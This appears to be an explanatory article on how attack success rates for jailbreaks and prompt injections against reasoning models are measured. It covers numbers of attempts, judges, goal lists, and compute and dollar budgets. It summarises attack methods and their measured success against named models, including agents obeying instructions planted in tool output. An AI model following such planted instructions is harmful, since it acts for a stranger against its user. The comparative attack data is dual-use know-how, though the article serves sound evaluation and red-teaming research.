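# Measuring attack success rates on reasoning models when compute varies

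## Reasoning models, attacks on them, and the attack success rate

The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attacks on an AI model that make it do something it should not. It is measured through red teaming, in which testers deliberately attack a system to find its faults, and researchers use it to compare models, attack methods and defences. Many of the models now being tested are reasoning models, which are language models that write out intermediate reasoning before giving a final answer. The length of this reasoning can vary, and longer reasoning uses more computing power, so the same model may have a different ASR at each length.

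Suppose a tester attacks a model on 100 things it should not do, first at low reasoning effort and then at high effort. The attacks succeed on 8 of the 100 at low effort and 4 at high effort, so the attack success rate (ASR) falls from 8% to 4%. Is the model safer at high effort?

High effort may be safer, but four successes rather than eight is not enough to show it. Both counts are small, so luck could account for some or all of the difference. A reader would also need to know how many tries the attacker had at each item, and whether both runs allowed the same number. The person or program that judged the responses may have misjudged some of them. "High effort" is only a setting and doesn't specify how much reasoning the model wrote. It also matters whether the attacker used a ready-made collection of attacks or designed them for this model at this setting. The two counts describe attacks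 that were run, but the claim that high effort is safer extends to attacks that nobody has run yet, so it needs more support. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) makes the underlying point in statistical terms.

Attack success rates matter in practice because developers publish them and policy reports draw on them. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that its model Mythos 5 had the best result so far on a test by the security company Gray Swan. The second update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a review for policymakers, cited declining success rates as a sign of progress. People are also giving models tools such as a browser or an email account, which turns them into agents that read pages and messages written by strangers. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes a public competition in which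 464 people attacked 13 models acting as such agents and succeeded against every model.

### Reasoning first, then the answer

A language model produces text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. An ordinary model starts its answer immediately, while a reasoning model first writes a chain of thought, in which it works through the problem, and then writes an answer that can draw on that work.

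The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) compares a model without reasoning to a reasoning model on a riddle about something that is dark in the morning, lives up high until it is ground, and stays dry until it is drowned. The model without reasoning answered "a sugar cube" and then justified the answer line by line, including the claim that white sugar looks dark once it is in coffee. The reasoning model went through the clues before answering. It listed a pencil, coffee beans and a candle, rejected the pencil and the candle because height has little to do with either, and chose the coffee bean.

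Every token takes computation, so a longer chain of thought uses more of it. Researchers call this inference-time or test-time compute, to distinguish it from the compute used in training. It varies even when the settings stay the same. A hard question usually draws out more reasoning than an easy one, and because models normally pick each token partly at random, two tries at the same question can differ in length. The person running the model can also ask for more or less reasoning, by choosing a level such as "low" or "high" or by capping the number of tokens. That choice is the requested effort. The number of reasoning tokens the model then writes on a given try is the realised length, which may not match the requested effort.

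People use long reasoning mainly because it improves answers to difficult questions in mathematics and science. It is less clear whether it also protects a model against attacks. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (2025), Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues at OpenAI found that it often did. But in *When Coding Agents Get Arms* (2026), which tested agents that act in the physical world, the attack success rate against GPT-6 Astra rose from 72% at low reasoning effort to 94% at high effort.

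### Jailbreaks and prompt injections

In a jailbreak, the attacker is the user. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, defines a jailbreak as an attack through the user's own prompts that is "intended to circumvent restrictions placed on model outputs". Most published tests use requests for dangerous or illegal help, but the request can also be harmless. For example, if a school's tutoring chatbot is not allowed to write pupils' essays, a pupil who gets it to write one by disguising the request has carried out a jailbreak.

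In a prompt injection, a third party rather than the user hides instructions in something the model will read, such as a web page, a document or a tool's output, and the model treats them as instructions it should follow. Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, built a set of 100 such scenarios at Google DeepMind. In one, a user asks an agent to arrange a tutoring session. The agent calls the booking tool, and the tool's reply contains an instruction planted by the attacker. If the attack works, the agent makes an unrelated entry in a health tracker instead of reporting the booking to the user.

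Nobody comes to harm from a stray entry in a health tracker, and the researchers chose such goals deliberately. A model may fall for a planted instruction and still hold back because it recognises the action as dangerous. A test with dangerous goals mixes the two abilities together; a test with harmless ones comes closer to measuring whether the model can tell its user's instructions from a stranger's. (NIST's vocabulary differs slightly. It calls the hidden-instruction attack "indirect" prompt injection, and has a "direct" kind in which the user does the injecting.)

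The same tricks sometimes work for both attacks, but Kurakin and colleagues insist that the problems are different because the threat models differ. A threat model states what the attacker wants, knows and can access, and what resources they have. To resist a jailbreak, the model has to judge whether the user may have what they ask for, whereas to resist a prompt injection, it has to notice that the instruction does not come from the user at all. A low ASR on jailbreaks is therefore poor evidence about prompt injection. If the tester in the invented case attacked only as a user, a company whose agent reads incoming mail can learn little from the fall from 8% to 4%.

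### White-box and black-box access

Attackers also differ in how much access they have to the model. An attacker with white-box access has the weights, which are the numbers set during training that determine what the model does. The attacker can use them to compute gradients, which show how a small change in the input would shift the output, and so can calculate how to improve an attack instead of guessing. An attacker with black-box access can only send queries and read the responses.

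NIST defines the white-box category somewhat more broadly, to include knowledge of the training data and the model's design. It also recognises a range of intermediate "gray-box" cases, such as an attacker who knows the design but not the weights. Most real attackers see only the ordinary interface, but NIST explains that white-box tests are useful because they show how a system holds up in the worst case. That case is realistic for open-weight models, since anyone can download the weights and gain white-box access.

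Zaremba and colleagues could run both white-box and black-box attacks on o1-preview and o1-mini because the models were their own company's. In one white-box attack, they used gradients to adjust the numerical form in which the model takes in text. Customers can't do this through the normal interface, and the researchers call the attack unrealistic, though perhaps useful for putting an upper bound on what an attacker could achieve. In a black-box attack, a second language model had up to 25 attempts at a target and received a description of how each earlier attempt had failed. This attack adapts to the model being attacked. Other attacks in the study were static, meaning that the attacker fixed them beforehand and used them unchanged on any model. A 4% success rate would mean something quite different for each of these types of attack.

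### Goals, attempts, judges and the rate

The invented tester had a list of 100 goals. A goal is one thing the attacker wants from the model, such as compliance with one forbidden request or one unwanted entry in a health tracker. An attempt is one response drawn from the attacked model. The judge is the person, rule or model that determines whether a response counts as a success.

With one attempt at each goal, the arithmetic could hardly be simpler:

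ASR = (1/n) × [J(q₁, y₁) + J(q₂, y₂) + … + J(qₙ, yₙ)]

Here n is the number of goals, qᵢ is the i-th goal and yᵢ is the model's response to the attack on it. J is the judge's verdict, 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. At low effort the invented tester had eight 1s and ninety-two 0s, so the attack success rate was 8%. *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026), a study of defences against jailbreaks, gives the same formula in words, as the number of jailbroken conversations divided by the total number.

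When an attacker can try more than once, the ASR can be a share of goals or a share of attempts. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) defines a version based on goals, in which a goal counts as a success if at least one attempt on it succeeds. Other studies report the share of attempts that succeed, which can be very different. If an attacker makes ten attempts at each of 100 goals, and succeeds once on each of eight goals and never on the rest, the ASR is 8% of goals but only 0.8% of attempts. The public competition on agents recorded 8,648 successes in about 271,000 attempts, or roughly 3%, which is not directly comparable to a share of goals.

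Extra attempts alone can produce the invented result. Suppose every attempt at every goal has a 0.83% chance of success, regardless of reasoning effort. An attacker should then succeed on about 8% of goals with ten attempts per goal and about 4% with five. If a tester allowed ten attempts at low effort but only five at high effort, perhaps because long reasoning is expensive, the ASR would halve even though each attempt was just as likely to succeed. Extra attempts also have a large effect in practice. In 2026, VentureBeat reported on the developer's own tests of prompt injections against Claude Opus 4.6 while it operated a graphical interface with extended reasoning and no added safeguards. The injections succeeded 17.8% of the time with one attempt and 78.6% of the time within 200 attempts.

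Chance alone could also produce an eight-to-four split. Suppose both runs had the same number of attempts and effort made no difference, so that each of the twelve successes was equally likely to come from either run. A split at least this uneven would still appear about 39% of the time, as often as twelve tosses of a fair coin give eight or more of the same side.

How hard it is to judge whether an attack succeeded depends on the attacker's goal. In several tests by Zaremba and colleagues, the attacker tried to make a model answer "42" to a sum with a different answer, which anyone can check. In another, planted text on a web page told the model to output the word "COMPROMISED", and the verdicts of a model acting as judge agreed perfectly with those of human evaluators. Responses to forbidden requests are harder to judge. The same researchers found that people often could not agree whether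 a response broke the rules, for instance when someone had asked for help with plagiarism and it was unclear whether the reply was general information or usable advice. Many studies still use a model or a simple rule as the judge, because there are too many responses for people to read, and have people check a sample. In *Breaking the Assumptions*, three people checked the sample and settled their disagreements by majority vote.

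The choice of judge can change the measured attack success rate as much as the change in effort did. In *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark of prompt injection against agents, a language model classified 19.6% of the attacked runs as compromised, while a fixed rule classified 15.4% as compromised. That gap of 4.2 percentage points is slightly larger than the difference between 8% and 4% at the two efforts. Runs that stop too soon also lower the rate, because no judge can find a success in them. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a rate of 3.2% in the benchmark, but a spending limit had cut its runs short, and *INFUSE* warns against reading the figure as robustness. This problem affects a model more at high effort than at low effort, because at high effort it uses more of any limit before it acts.

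## What an attack success rate estimates

A claim about safety based on the invented tester's 8% and 4% is a generalisation, and Chouldechova and colleagues compare the problem to a drug trial. Suppose 65% of patients on a new treatment are alive after three years, against 40% on the standard one. Those figures describe the people in the trial, but a doctor who prescribes the new treatment because of them is relying on a claim about patients in general. Anyone who calls the new treatment "superior" also assumes that three-year survival is the right thing to compare, although the treatments may differ in side effects and cost.

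An attack success rate (ASR) is an estimate computed from a sample. The quantity it estimates, called the estimand, is the probability that a certain kind of attack succeeds on a certain kind of goal. A claim that one model or setting is safer than another is a claim about estimands. If a clinical trial measured survival after two years for a new treatment and after three years for an old one, enrolling more patients would not make the comparison valid. Chouldechova and colleagues argue that published comparisons of ASRs often make this kind of mistake.

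### The probabilistic threat model

To say exactly what an ASR estimates, they extend the idea of a threat model so that it defines a probability. Their probabilistic threat model has three parts. The success criterion, s, settles for any goal and any response whether the response really is the undesirable behaviour, as an ideal expert would decide it. The goal distribution, D, is the population of goals that the claim is about, with some goals likelier than others. The conditions, C, cover the attacker's access, information and resources. With one attempt per goal, the estimand is

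α = P[s(q, y) = 1]

where q is a goal drawn at random from D and y is the model's response to an attack on it under the conditions C. The ASR has the same form, but with a judge J in place of s and a finite list of goals in place of D. Either substitute can be a poor one.

A success criterion can be precise but useless, like Chouldechova and colleagues' example of a rule that counts a response as unsafe if it contains the word "hibiscus". The criteria in real studies are more sensible, but they vary. When the industry consortium MLCommons built a jailbreak benchmark, its team could not always reproduce the success rates in the papers that introduced the attacks. Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026), in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, attribute this partly to differing definitions of success. Some studies count any response that does not explicitly refuse, some require a real attempt at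 an answer, and others count only a response that achieves the harmful purpose.

For a reasoning model, the criterion must also specify whether it covers the chain of thought or only the final answer. *TRACE* (2026), a benchmark for tools that detect unsafe output, includes cases where the chain of thought contains unsafe material and the final answer does not. Whether such a case counts as a success depends partly on whether the attacker can read the chain of thought. The choice could also affect comparisons between effort levels, because a criterion that covers the chain of thought applies to more text at high effort, and unsafe material can appear anywhere in that text.

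The MLCommons team also filtered its goals heavily. It ran about 12,000 test requests on 12 systems and kept only those that drew unsafe responses from at least two. It then ranked the remainder by how many systems had responded safely and took the top 75 in each of 11 categories of harm. Two reviewers picked 24 from each 75, preferring short, direct requests that suited many kinds of attack. This is a reasonable way to find goals that most models resist but some do not, so that an attack has something to overcome. An ASR on those 264 goals estimates success on goals of that type. Because the team did not sample the goals from what people who try to misuse chatbots ask, the ASR does not estimate how often those people get what they want.

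Chouldechova and colleagues set two requirements that are together sufficient for a meaningful comparison of ASRs. Conceptual coherence means that the two estimands are worth comparing, so that a difference between them would bear on the claim. Measurement validity means that each ASR accurately measures its own estimand. In an earlier workshop paper, *AI Red Teaming Through the Lens of Measurement Theory*, Chouldechova et al. (2024) concluded more pessimistically that ASRs generally should not be compared across time, settings or systems.

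Testing both sides with the same procedure does not guarantee a valid comparison. A benchmark may measure one version of a model well but be useless for the next if the developer has trained that version on the benchmark's questions. The procedures don't always have to be identical, either. To compare toxic speech in English and French, a tester needs one definition but two sets of test material.

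### How combining attempts changes the estimand

Comparisons between studies often lack conceptual coherence because several attempts at the same goal are combined in different ways. ASR@1 is the success rate with one attempt per goal, and ASR@k is the share of goals on which at least one of k attempts succeeds. These are different estimands, though both are often called "the attack success rate" in papers.

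Chouldechova and colleagues' main example comes from a 2023 paper by Yangsibo Huang and colleagues, who compared two jailbreaks on Llama 2 13B Chat. Huang's method leaves the request unchanged and varies the sampling settings, which control how randomly the model picks each token. The other method uses gradients to search for a string of characters to add to the request. Huang and colleagues reported an ASR of 0.89 for varying the settings and 0.31 for the gradient search, and concluded that their method was more effective.

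The two figures are based on different numbers of responses per request. For each request, Huang's team drew eight responses at each of 49 sampling settings, for a total of 392. A scoring model picked the most promising one, and the judge ruled on it. The gradient search ran for 500 steps on each request, and the model then produced one response for the judge. So 0.89 is in effect an ASR@392, and 0.31 is an ASR@1.

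That difference alone can produce an enormous gap. If each response to a request has probability p of being a success, independently of the others, the probability of at least one success in k responses is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

With p = 0.01 and k = 392, this is 1 − 0.99³⁹², or about 0.98. The success rate of an attack that works on one response in a hundred would have exceeded the reported 0.89. This doesn't show that the gradient search is the better attack, and Chouldechova and colleagues don't claim that it is. They suggest a fairer test that also gives the gradient search 392 tries per request, using strings from different steps of its search.

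Changing the number and arrangement of attempts can reverse the ranking of two attacks. Nguyen and colleagues tested a jailbreak that wraps the request in fiction and another that repeatedly rewrites it, both on the small open model Vicuna 7B. The fiction attack scored 32% with one response per goal, and the rewriting attack scored 64% with up to 25. When each could have at most five, the fiction attack scored 66% and the rewriting attack 16%. The number of responses may not explain the whole reversal, because the rewriting attack also went from five separate searches to one.

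### The same average, spread over more goals

Huang and colleagues had also claimed that some sampling settings make models more vulnerable. Chouldechova and colleagues checked this by rerunning the experiment with 49 responses to each of the same 100 requests at every setting. They also added two higher temperatures (temperature is the main control on randomness). On Llama 2 13B Chat, ASR@1 stayed near 0.2 except at the highest temperatures, while ASR@49 rose as the settings became more random.

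More randomness spread the successes over more requests. With little randomness, a few requests succeeded almost every time and most never did. Adding randomness made many of the successful requests less reliable, but gave others a small chance of success where they had practically none. The average one-attempt success rate hardly changed, but an attacker with 49 tries gains a lot when a request goes from no chance to a small one, and loses little when a near-certain request becomes only likely. On the smaller Llama 2 7B Chat, however, the one-attempt rate rose more clearly with temperature.

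Reasoning effort could have the same kind of effect, and the invented tester would miss it. Suppose that at low effort eight of the 100 goals succeed on every attempt and the other 92 never succeed, while at high effort every goal succeeds on 4% of attempts. With one attempt per goal, the expected ASR is 8% at low effort and 4% at high effort. With 50 attempts per goal, it stays at 8% at low effort but rises to about 87% at high effort. High effort is then safer against an attacker who tries each goal once but far more dangerous against one who tries 50 times. These figures are made up, and nothing suggests that real models behave so neatly, but a tester who reports only ASR@1 cannot rule out such a reversal.

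Repeated sampling also makes it harder to tell what a jailbreak contributes. Junjie Chu and colleagues gave each of 17 jailbreak methods about 50 tries per request and compared the results with a baseline in which the model received each unaltered request once. On Llama 2 7B Chat, the baseline success rate was 0.31 and the best jailbreak's was 0.88. When Chouldechova and colleagues gave the same 160 unaltered requests 50 tries each at a temperature of 2.0, the success rate was 0.83. They used a different judge, so 0.83 and 0.88 are not strictly comparable, but most of the other jailbreaks had scored below 0.6 on that model. Much of the jailbreaks' apparent advantage over the baseline may have come from the repeated tries.

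A temperature of 2.0 is far above normal use, but Nguyen and colleagues found a similar effect at 0.8, the default in a popular program for running open models. With one try per request, none of their 50 unaltered requests succeeded against Llama 2 7B according to any of three judges. With 100 tries per request, the success rate was 50% according to the strictest judge and 100% according to one that only checked for refusal phrases. Some of the responses were incoherent, and an informal count by hand gave a rate of about 42%. The size of the effect therefore depends heavily on the judge.

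An attack's success rate also depends on its settings. In *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026) ran one automated jailbreak on Mistral 7B in nine versions, combining three templates with one, two or three rounds of refinement. The best version succeeded on 69% of 100 goals, the average over all nine was 39.7%, and at least one version succeeded on 88% of goals. The first number applies to an attacker who already knows the best version, the second to one who picks a version blindly, and the third to one who tries them all. A paper that reports only the 69% overstates what a typical version achieves and understates what an attacker could achieve by trying all nine.

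*The Great Pretender* (Monteuuis, Chen and Petit, 2026) also proposes a stricter definition of success, which counts a jailbreak only if all of k verdicts on it are "harmful", because a jailbreak that works reliably is, they argue, more dangerous than one that worked once by luck. Going from one verdict to ten lowered the success rate by 12 to 24 percentage points in each of the 11 combinations of attack, model and judge they tried. The decline disappeared when they removed the randomness from the judge, so it mostly reflects inconsistent verdicts on borderline responses. Reliability matters a great deal to someone who wants a jailbreak to share with others, but an attacker who needs one forbidden answer needs it only once, so "all of k" is the wrong estimand for that attacker even with a perfect judge.

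### Test requests that break no rule

Even when two estimands match, the list of goals may be a poor sample of D. Chouldechova and colleagues became suspicious of the 160 requests in Chu's comparison because so many succeeded without a jailbreak. Depending on the model, 31% to 52% did so on the first try, and in some categories, such as adult content, 80% or more did. These rates mean either that the models were very unsafe or that the requests were not very harmful.

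Chu and colleagues wrote ten requests for each of 16 categories of behaviour that the big providers' usage policies prohibit. The adult-content requests included questions about how to use adult dating apps successfully and how adult websites' subscriptions work. Chouldechova and colleagues could find no reasonable reading of the policies that prohibits answering such questions.

They then checked all ten requests in the political category against the OpenAI policy that was probably in force at the time. Answering would clearly have broken the policy for one request and clearly not for two, and the other seven were borderline. Many of the requests asked whether the model *could* do something, such as write campaign material for particular groups of voters, without giving the details it would need. Llama 3 responded to one of these by asking for more information. Chu's team had reported an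 ASR above 0.80 for this category on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 as evidence that jailbreaks worked despite OpenAI's ban. The audit is small, covering ten requests in one category, and the "borderline" judgments are open to argument. Still, with only one clear violation, the ASR is weak evidence that jailbreaks got around the ban.

Requests like these could distort a comparison between reasoning efforts in either direction. A model that reasons for longer might conclude that a question about dating apps is allowed and answer it, and the judge would count this appropriate answer as a successful attack. Or the longer reasoning might lead the model to refuse, which would lower the ASR without making anyone safer.

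### From a lower rate to a safer model

"The ASR is lower at high effort, so high effort is safer" sounds like a single step. Written out in full, it is an argument with five premises:

1. The measured ASR was lower at high effort than at low effort.
2. The two ASRs have comparable estimands. The success criterion, the goals, the attacker's resources and the way of combining attempts are the same, and only the effort differs.
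3. Each ASR is close enough to its estimand that the lower ASR belongs to the lower estimand.
4. The attackers in the threat model are the ones that the conclusion is about.
5. A lower probability of attack success makes a model safer.

Premise 1 is a matter of record. Premise 2, conceptual coherence, fails if the tester allowed ten attempts at low effort and five at high effort, or counted unsafe reasoning at only one effort level. Coherence is easier to maintain when testing one model at two effort levels than when comparing two papers, because the tester can keep the goals, the attack and the number of attempts fixed.

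Premise 3 is that the measurements are valid, and several of the problems already described give reason to doubt it. With eight successes against four, chance could easily have put the two rates in the wrong order. A judge may make more mistakes on responses from one effort level than from the other. The list of goals may contain requests that break no rule. A token limit may cut short more of the high-effort runs.

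Premise 4 fails when the tester used a static attack but the conclusion is about attackers who will adapt to the model. It also fails when the tests used jailbreaks but the concern is prompt injection. In both cases, the ASRs may still be accurate for the attacks tested.

Premise 5 can fail even when the rates are accurate and cover the right attackers. A model can lower its ASR by refusing more requests of every kind, which is why *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026) pairs the ASR with the over-refusal rate, the share of harmless requests that a model wrongly refuses. The MLCommons team notes that, in the extreme case, "a system that does nothing is vacuously safe". Three of the eight systems in its benchmark gave fewer unsafe responses to disguised requests than to plain ones. Maple and colleagues say that this could be real robustness, but that the systems might also have failed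 to understand the disguised requests, or refused them because they looked like jailbreaks.

An ASR also doesn't measure severity. It counts a vague answer about plagiarism and a detailed one about a weapon as one success each, so four successes can be worse than eight. OpenAI's *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) grades unsafe responses on a four-level scale that combines how bad the harm could be with how likely it is. It reports that a new training method made failures rarer and the remaining ones milder, but an ASR could have shown only the change in frequency.

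Concluding that *longer reasoning* is safer, and not just the high setting, also requires evidence that the model reasoned for longer at that setting. If a premise is false, the two ASRs are not good evidence that high effort is safer, though it may still be.

### Red teaming without a rate

Much red teaming does not try to estimate a rate, and Chouldechova and colleagues do not apply their requirements to it. They describe it as a kind of "existence proof", in which a tester looks for an example of bad behaviour that nobody knew about.

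Microsoft's red team works largely in this way. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich et al., 2025) lists "AI red teaming is not safety benchmarking" as one of its eight lessons. In one operation, the team found that a model that reads both text and images usually refused to produce illegal content when the instruction was in text, but often complied when it was in an image. The developers could start fixing that weakness without knowing whether "often" meant 40% or 70%. In another, the team connected a jailbroken model to speech software to find out whether it could run a scam by voice. No benchmark covered that kind of harm, so there was no rate to compare.

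One example is enough to refute a claim that a model never does something, but it cannot support a claim that the model does it less often at high effort, because a determined tester may find an example at both effort levels. Bullwinkel and colleagues say that their team's exploration helps define new categories of harm and build tests for them, so an isolated example may still become one of the goals in a later ASR measurement.

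## The attacker's budget: attempts, tokens and computation

An attacker who keeps trying succeeds on more goals, so any single ASR is one point on a curve of ASR@k against k, the number of attempts per goal. The curve never falls as k grows, but its shape can vary a great deal. Two attacks can have the same ASR@100 of 90%, even though one reaches 90% on the first attempt and the other needs all 100. The first is far more useful to an attacker who gets only five attempts.

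The average number of target calls measures this speed. A target call is the same thing as an attempt. With a budget of B calls per goal, the average is

(c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ) / n

where cᵢ is the call on which goal i first succeeds, or B if it never does. Suppose the budget is 100 and there are three goals, of which one succeeds on call 2, one on call 10 and one not at all. The average is (2 + 10 + 100)/3, or about 37. The failed goal contributes 100 only because the evaluator stopped there, so for an attack that often fails, the average mostly reflects the chosen budget. It needs the ASR beside it.

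### Eleven attacks with the same number of calls

Published success rates often come from attacks with very unequal budgets, like the 392 responses against one in Huang's comparison. *Fair ASR* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) reran 11 black-box jailbreaks with at most 100 target calls per request. Three use fixed, human-written templates, one makes small random changes to the request and tries again, and seven use a second language model to write or revise the attack. The targets were two Llama 3.1 models, GPT-4o, and OpenAI's open-weight reasoning models gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b. Refusals, blocked responses and warm-up queries all counted towards the budget.

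The ranking of the attacks depended on the budget. On Llama 3.1 8B, an attack that searches through a branching tree of rewrites succeeded on 60.5% of 200 requests within five calls, compared with 43.5% for the random changes. Within 100 calls, the random changes succeeded on 96.0% and the tree search on 91.5%. That is a difference of nine requests, and He and colleagues warn against reading much into small differences at a single budget. But the ranking also reversed on a second set of 100 requests, averaged over all five models. The tree search led by 36.4% to 27.2% at five calls, the two were level at 30 calls, and the random changes led by 78.6% to 71.6% at 100.

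The curves for the template attacks differ because they end when the templates run out. The evaluators had removed the randomness from the targets' responses, so sending the same template twice would have produced the same response, and an attack with eight templates ended after eight calls. One such attack still reached a 95.5% success rate on Llama 3.1 8B.

The attacks differed most on the reasoning models. This table gives the share of the 200 requests on which each attack succeeded within 100 calls, with the average number of target calls in brackets.

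| Attack | Llama 3.1 8B | gpt-oss-20b | gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree search | 91.5% (16.2) | 58.0% (61.2) | 22.5% (85.7) |
| Random changes | 96.0% (27.4) | 92.0% (37.2) | 71.0% (60.9) |
| Rewriting inside a scenario | 99.0% (2.5) | 99.5% (3.2) | 97.0% (7.1) |

The scenario attack succeeded on nearly everything against gpt-oss-120b, although testing with the tree search alone might have made the model seem fairly robust. The scenario attack needed almost three times as many calls on gpt-oss-120b as on Llama, but ASR@100 hardly reflects this difference.

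These results do not show that reasoning made the gpt-oss models harder to attack. The models differ from Llama in many other ways, and the evaluators ran them only at the highest reasoning effort. They also capped each response at 3,072 tokens, including reasoning, so some attempts may have ended before the model answered.

Budgets matter for attacks that unfold over a conversation too. *MT-JailBench* (2026) compared such attacks under generous limits, of up to 50 interactions, and under tighter ones. Some depended heavily on the budget, while others held fairly steady. On recent models, extra steps can bring quickly diminishing returns. In *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026), 247 of the 477 successes of a tree-search attack against Claude Fable 5 came at the first step, and by the third step new successes had become much rarer. That describes one attack's curve,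 and a different attack on the same model might keep climbing. (Estimating how far a curve rises beyond the largest budget tested is a separate statistical problem.)

### Adding up the computation

Because target calls leave out the work an attacker does between calls, He and colleagues counted calls to the attacker's own model separately. To reach a 60% success rate on Llama 3.1 8B, the scenario attack needed one target call per request but about 17 calls to the attacker's model. A simpler attack, which repeatedly revises one prompt, needed up to 13 target calls but only about 7 attacker calls. Neither attack uses fewer resources in general. *SoK* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of jailbreaks and defences, describes the computing and access costs of elaborate attacks as a limit on using them at scale.

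One way to compare such attacks is to convert everything into floating-point operations (FLOPs), the basic arithmetic steps that a computer performs when it runs a model. Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, borrow the idea from classical security, where the "work factor" of a system is the computation needed to break it. They use a standard approximation:

FLOPs ≈ 2 × N × L

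Here N is the number of parameters in the model and L is the number of tokens it processes. For each step of an attack, they add up the computation used to run the target, compute gradients if the attack uses them, run the attacker's model if there is one, and run the judge. Computing gradients takes roughly twice as much computation as running the model forwards. They then plot the share of successful attacks against the average computation used per request, and find the amount at which an attack first succeeds half the time.

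The study covered ten open models of up to 8 billion parameters and three attacks, each with at most ten steps. All three attacks reached 100% ASR against the base version of Tulu 3 8B, which had no safety training, so ASR at ten steps does not distinguish them. But the gradient attack needed 59.3 trillion operations per request to reach 50%, compared with 9.2 trillion for an attack using ready-made templates.

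Larger models take more computation to attack, but mainly with the gradient attack. Between the 0.5-billion and 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5, the computation needed for 50% success rose 20-fold for the gradient attack and only 2.8-fold for the templates. Ehghaghi and colleagues conclude that size protects against attacks that need a lot of computation and does little against those that need less. The success rates at ten steps support this, falling from 99% to 73% for the gradient attack and only from 99% to 94% for the templates. However, part of the difference in computation arises because the totals include the judge. The judge had 8 billion parameters and read around 2,000 tokens for each verdict, while the target typically wrote 180 to 320. By the formula, judging a template attack on the 7-billion-parameter model takes several times as much computation as generating the response.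 The judge's computation does not grow with the target's size, so including it makes the measured increase smaller. An attacker who reads the answers in person would not need that computation.

Extra safety training made Qwen3 4B harder to break by repeated revision but easier to break with the gradient attack. The success rate of repeated revision at ten steps fell from 98% to 75%, while that of the gradient attack rose from 36% to 67%. Even under repeated revision, the safety-trained model was more robust only at larger amounts of computation, and the original was more robust at smaller amounts. Testing at a single compute budget would not have shown this reversal.

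### Objections to a single unit

He and colleagues object to using FLOPs as the only measure, for two reasons. First, outsiders generally do not know how much computation a closed model uses per response, so they can only estimate the attacker's total. Second, two attacks with equal FLOPs can carry very different risks of getting caught. An attacker can compute gradients on a private copy of an open model without anyone noticing, whereas every query to a commercial model passes through a provider that may limit the rate of queries, issue a warning or suspend the account.

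Ehghaghi and colleagues defend the use of FLOPs by arguing that they do not depend on the hardware and can be converted into energy, time or money with a suitable factor. This works well for an attacker who runs everything on their own machines, but less well for one who buys access to a closed model, because that attacker pays the seller's price regardless of the computation behind it.

Menon and Cheng (2026), in *Beyond Attack Success Rate*, build the risk of detection into the score. A success on the first call counts as 1, and later successes count for less, down to a minimum of 0.8 at the end of the budget. They recommend reporting this score alongside the ordinary ASR, but they chose the size of the penalty without testing it against any real detection system. For the repeated-revision attack, the discount is exactly one fifth on each of three models (from 60% to 48%, for example).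 That is the maximum penalty, applied as though every success had used the full budget, so the discounted score does not show how early the successes came, which the full curve would.

An attacker's budget can also be measured in money. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), from the research group FAR.AI, estimates what an attacker would spend to find a "universal" jailbreak, one that works on at least 75% of the goals in a field such as chemical weapons or hacking. The estimate is roughly the price per attempt multiplied by the number of attempts per candidate jailbreak and the number of candidates an attacker would try. In the fields where the researchers found a universal jailbreak, the estimates were $102 to $206 for Grok 4.5 and $307 to $581 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. They found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one, if one exists,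 would cost more than $14,200 per field.

The estimates assume that the attacker tries each candidate on eight goals before paying for a full test. Without that screening, the range for Grok 4.5 becomes $719 to $954. The estimates also include the price of the tokens in each attempt, so if a model reasons for longer, the dollar cost of breaking it goes up even when each attempt is just as likely to succeed.

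### When longer reasoning makes each attempt dearer

The same difficulty arises in any comparison of reasoning effort levels. OpenAI hides its models' reasoning tokens from customers but charges for them at the output rate, and a response can use from a few hundred to tens of thousands of them. An attacker with a fixed amount of money may therefore get far fewer attempts at high effort.

Suppose that high effort halves the chance of success per attempt, from 2% to 1%, and uses eight times as many tokens. If attempts are independent and every goal is equally hard, the chances of at least one success are:

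| Comparison | Low effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt each | 2% | 1% |
| Equal attempts (100 each) | 87% | 63% |
| Equal tokens (100 attempts against 12.5) | 87% | 12% |

Nothing about the model changes between the last two rows. With equal attempts, high effort lowers the attacker's chance of success by about a quarter. With equal tokens, it lowers it by more than four fifths. (Nobody can make half an attempt, but 12 or 13 attempts give nearly the same answer.)

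The resources an attacker needs per success also depend on whether attempts or tokens are counted. *TRACE* divides the average resources the attacker uses per goal by the ASR, and uses the ratio between the results for a defended and an undefended model as an index of robustness. In this example, a success takes an average of 50 attempts at low effort and 100 at high effort, so the index is 2. If the unit is instead the number of tokens in one low-effort attempt, a success takes an average of 50 units at low effort and 800 at high effort, so the index is 16.

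Most of the safety gain at equal tokens arises because each high-effort attempt uses eight times as many tokens, which leaves the attacker with fewer attempts. If longer reasoning left the chance of success at 2% per attempt, an attacker with 12.5 attempts would have only a 22% chance of succeeding, compared with 87% at low effort. Even if high effort doubled the chance per attempt to 4%, the equal-token figure would be 40%, and high effort would still look much safer. If longer reasoning didn't change the chance per attempt, a seller could get the same protection against an attacker on a fixed budget by charging eight times as much for the low-effort model.

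FLOPs also have this property. By the approximation above, a model that processes eight times as many tokens uses about eight times as many FLOPs.

### Who pays, and what runs out first

An equal-token comparison fits an attacker who pays for each token, can send as many queries as they can afford, and has no reason to fear detection. One example is someone running an open-weight model on rented computers. Expense is a real obstacle for this attacker, so counting it makes sense.

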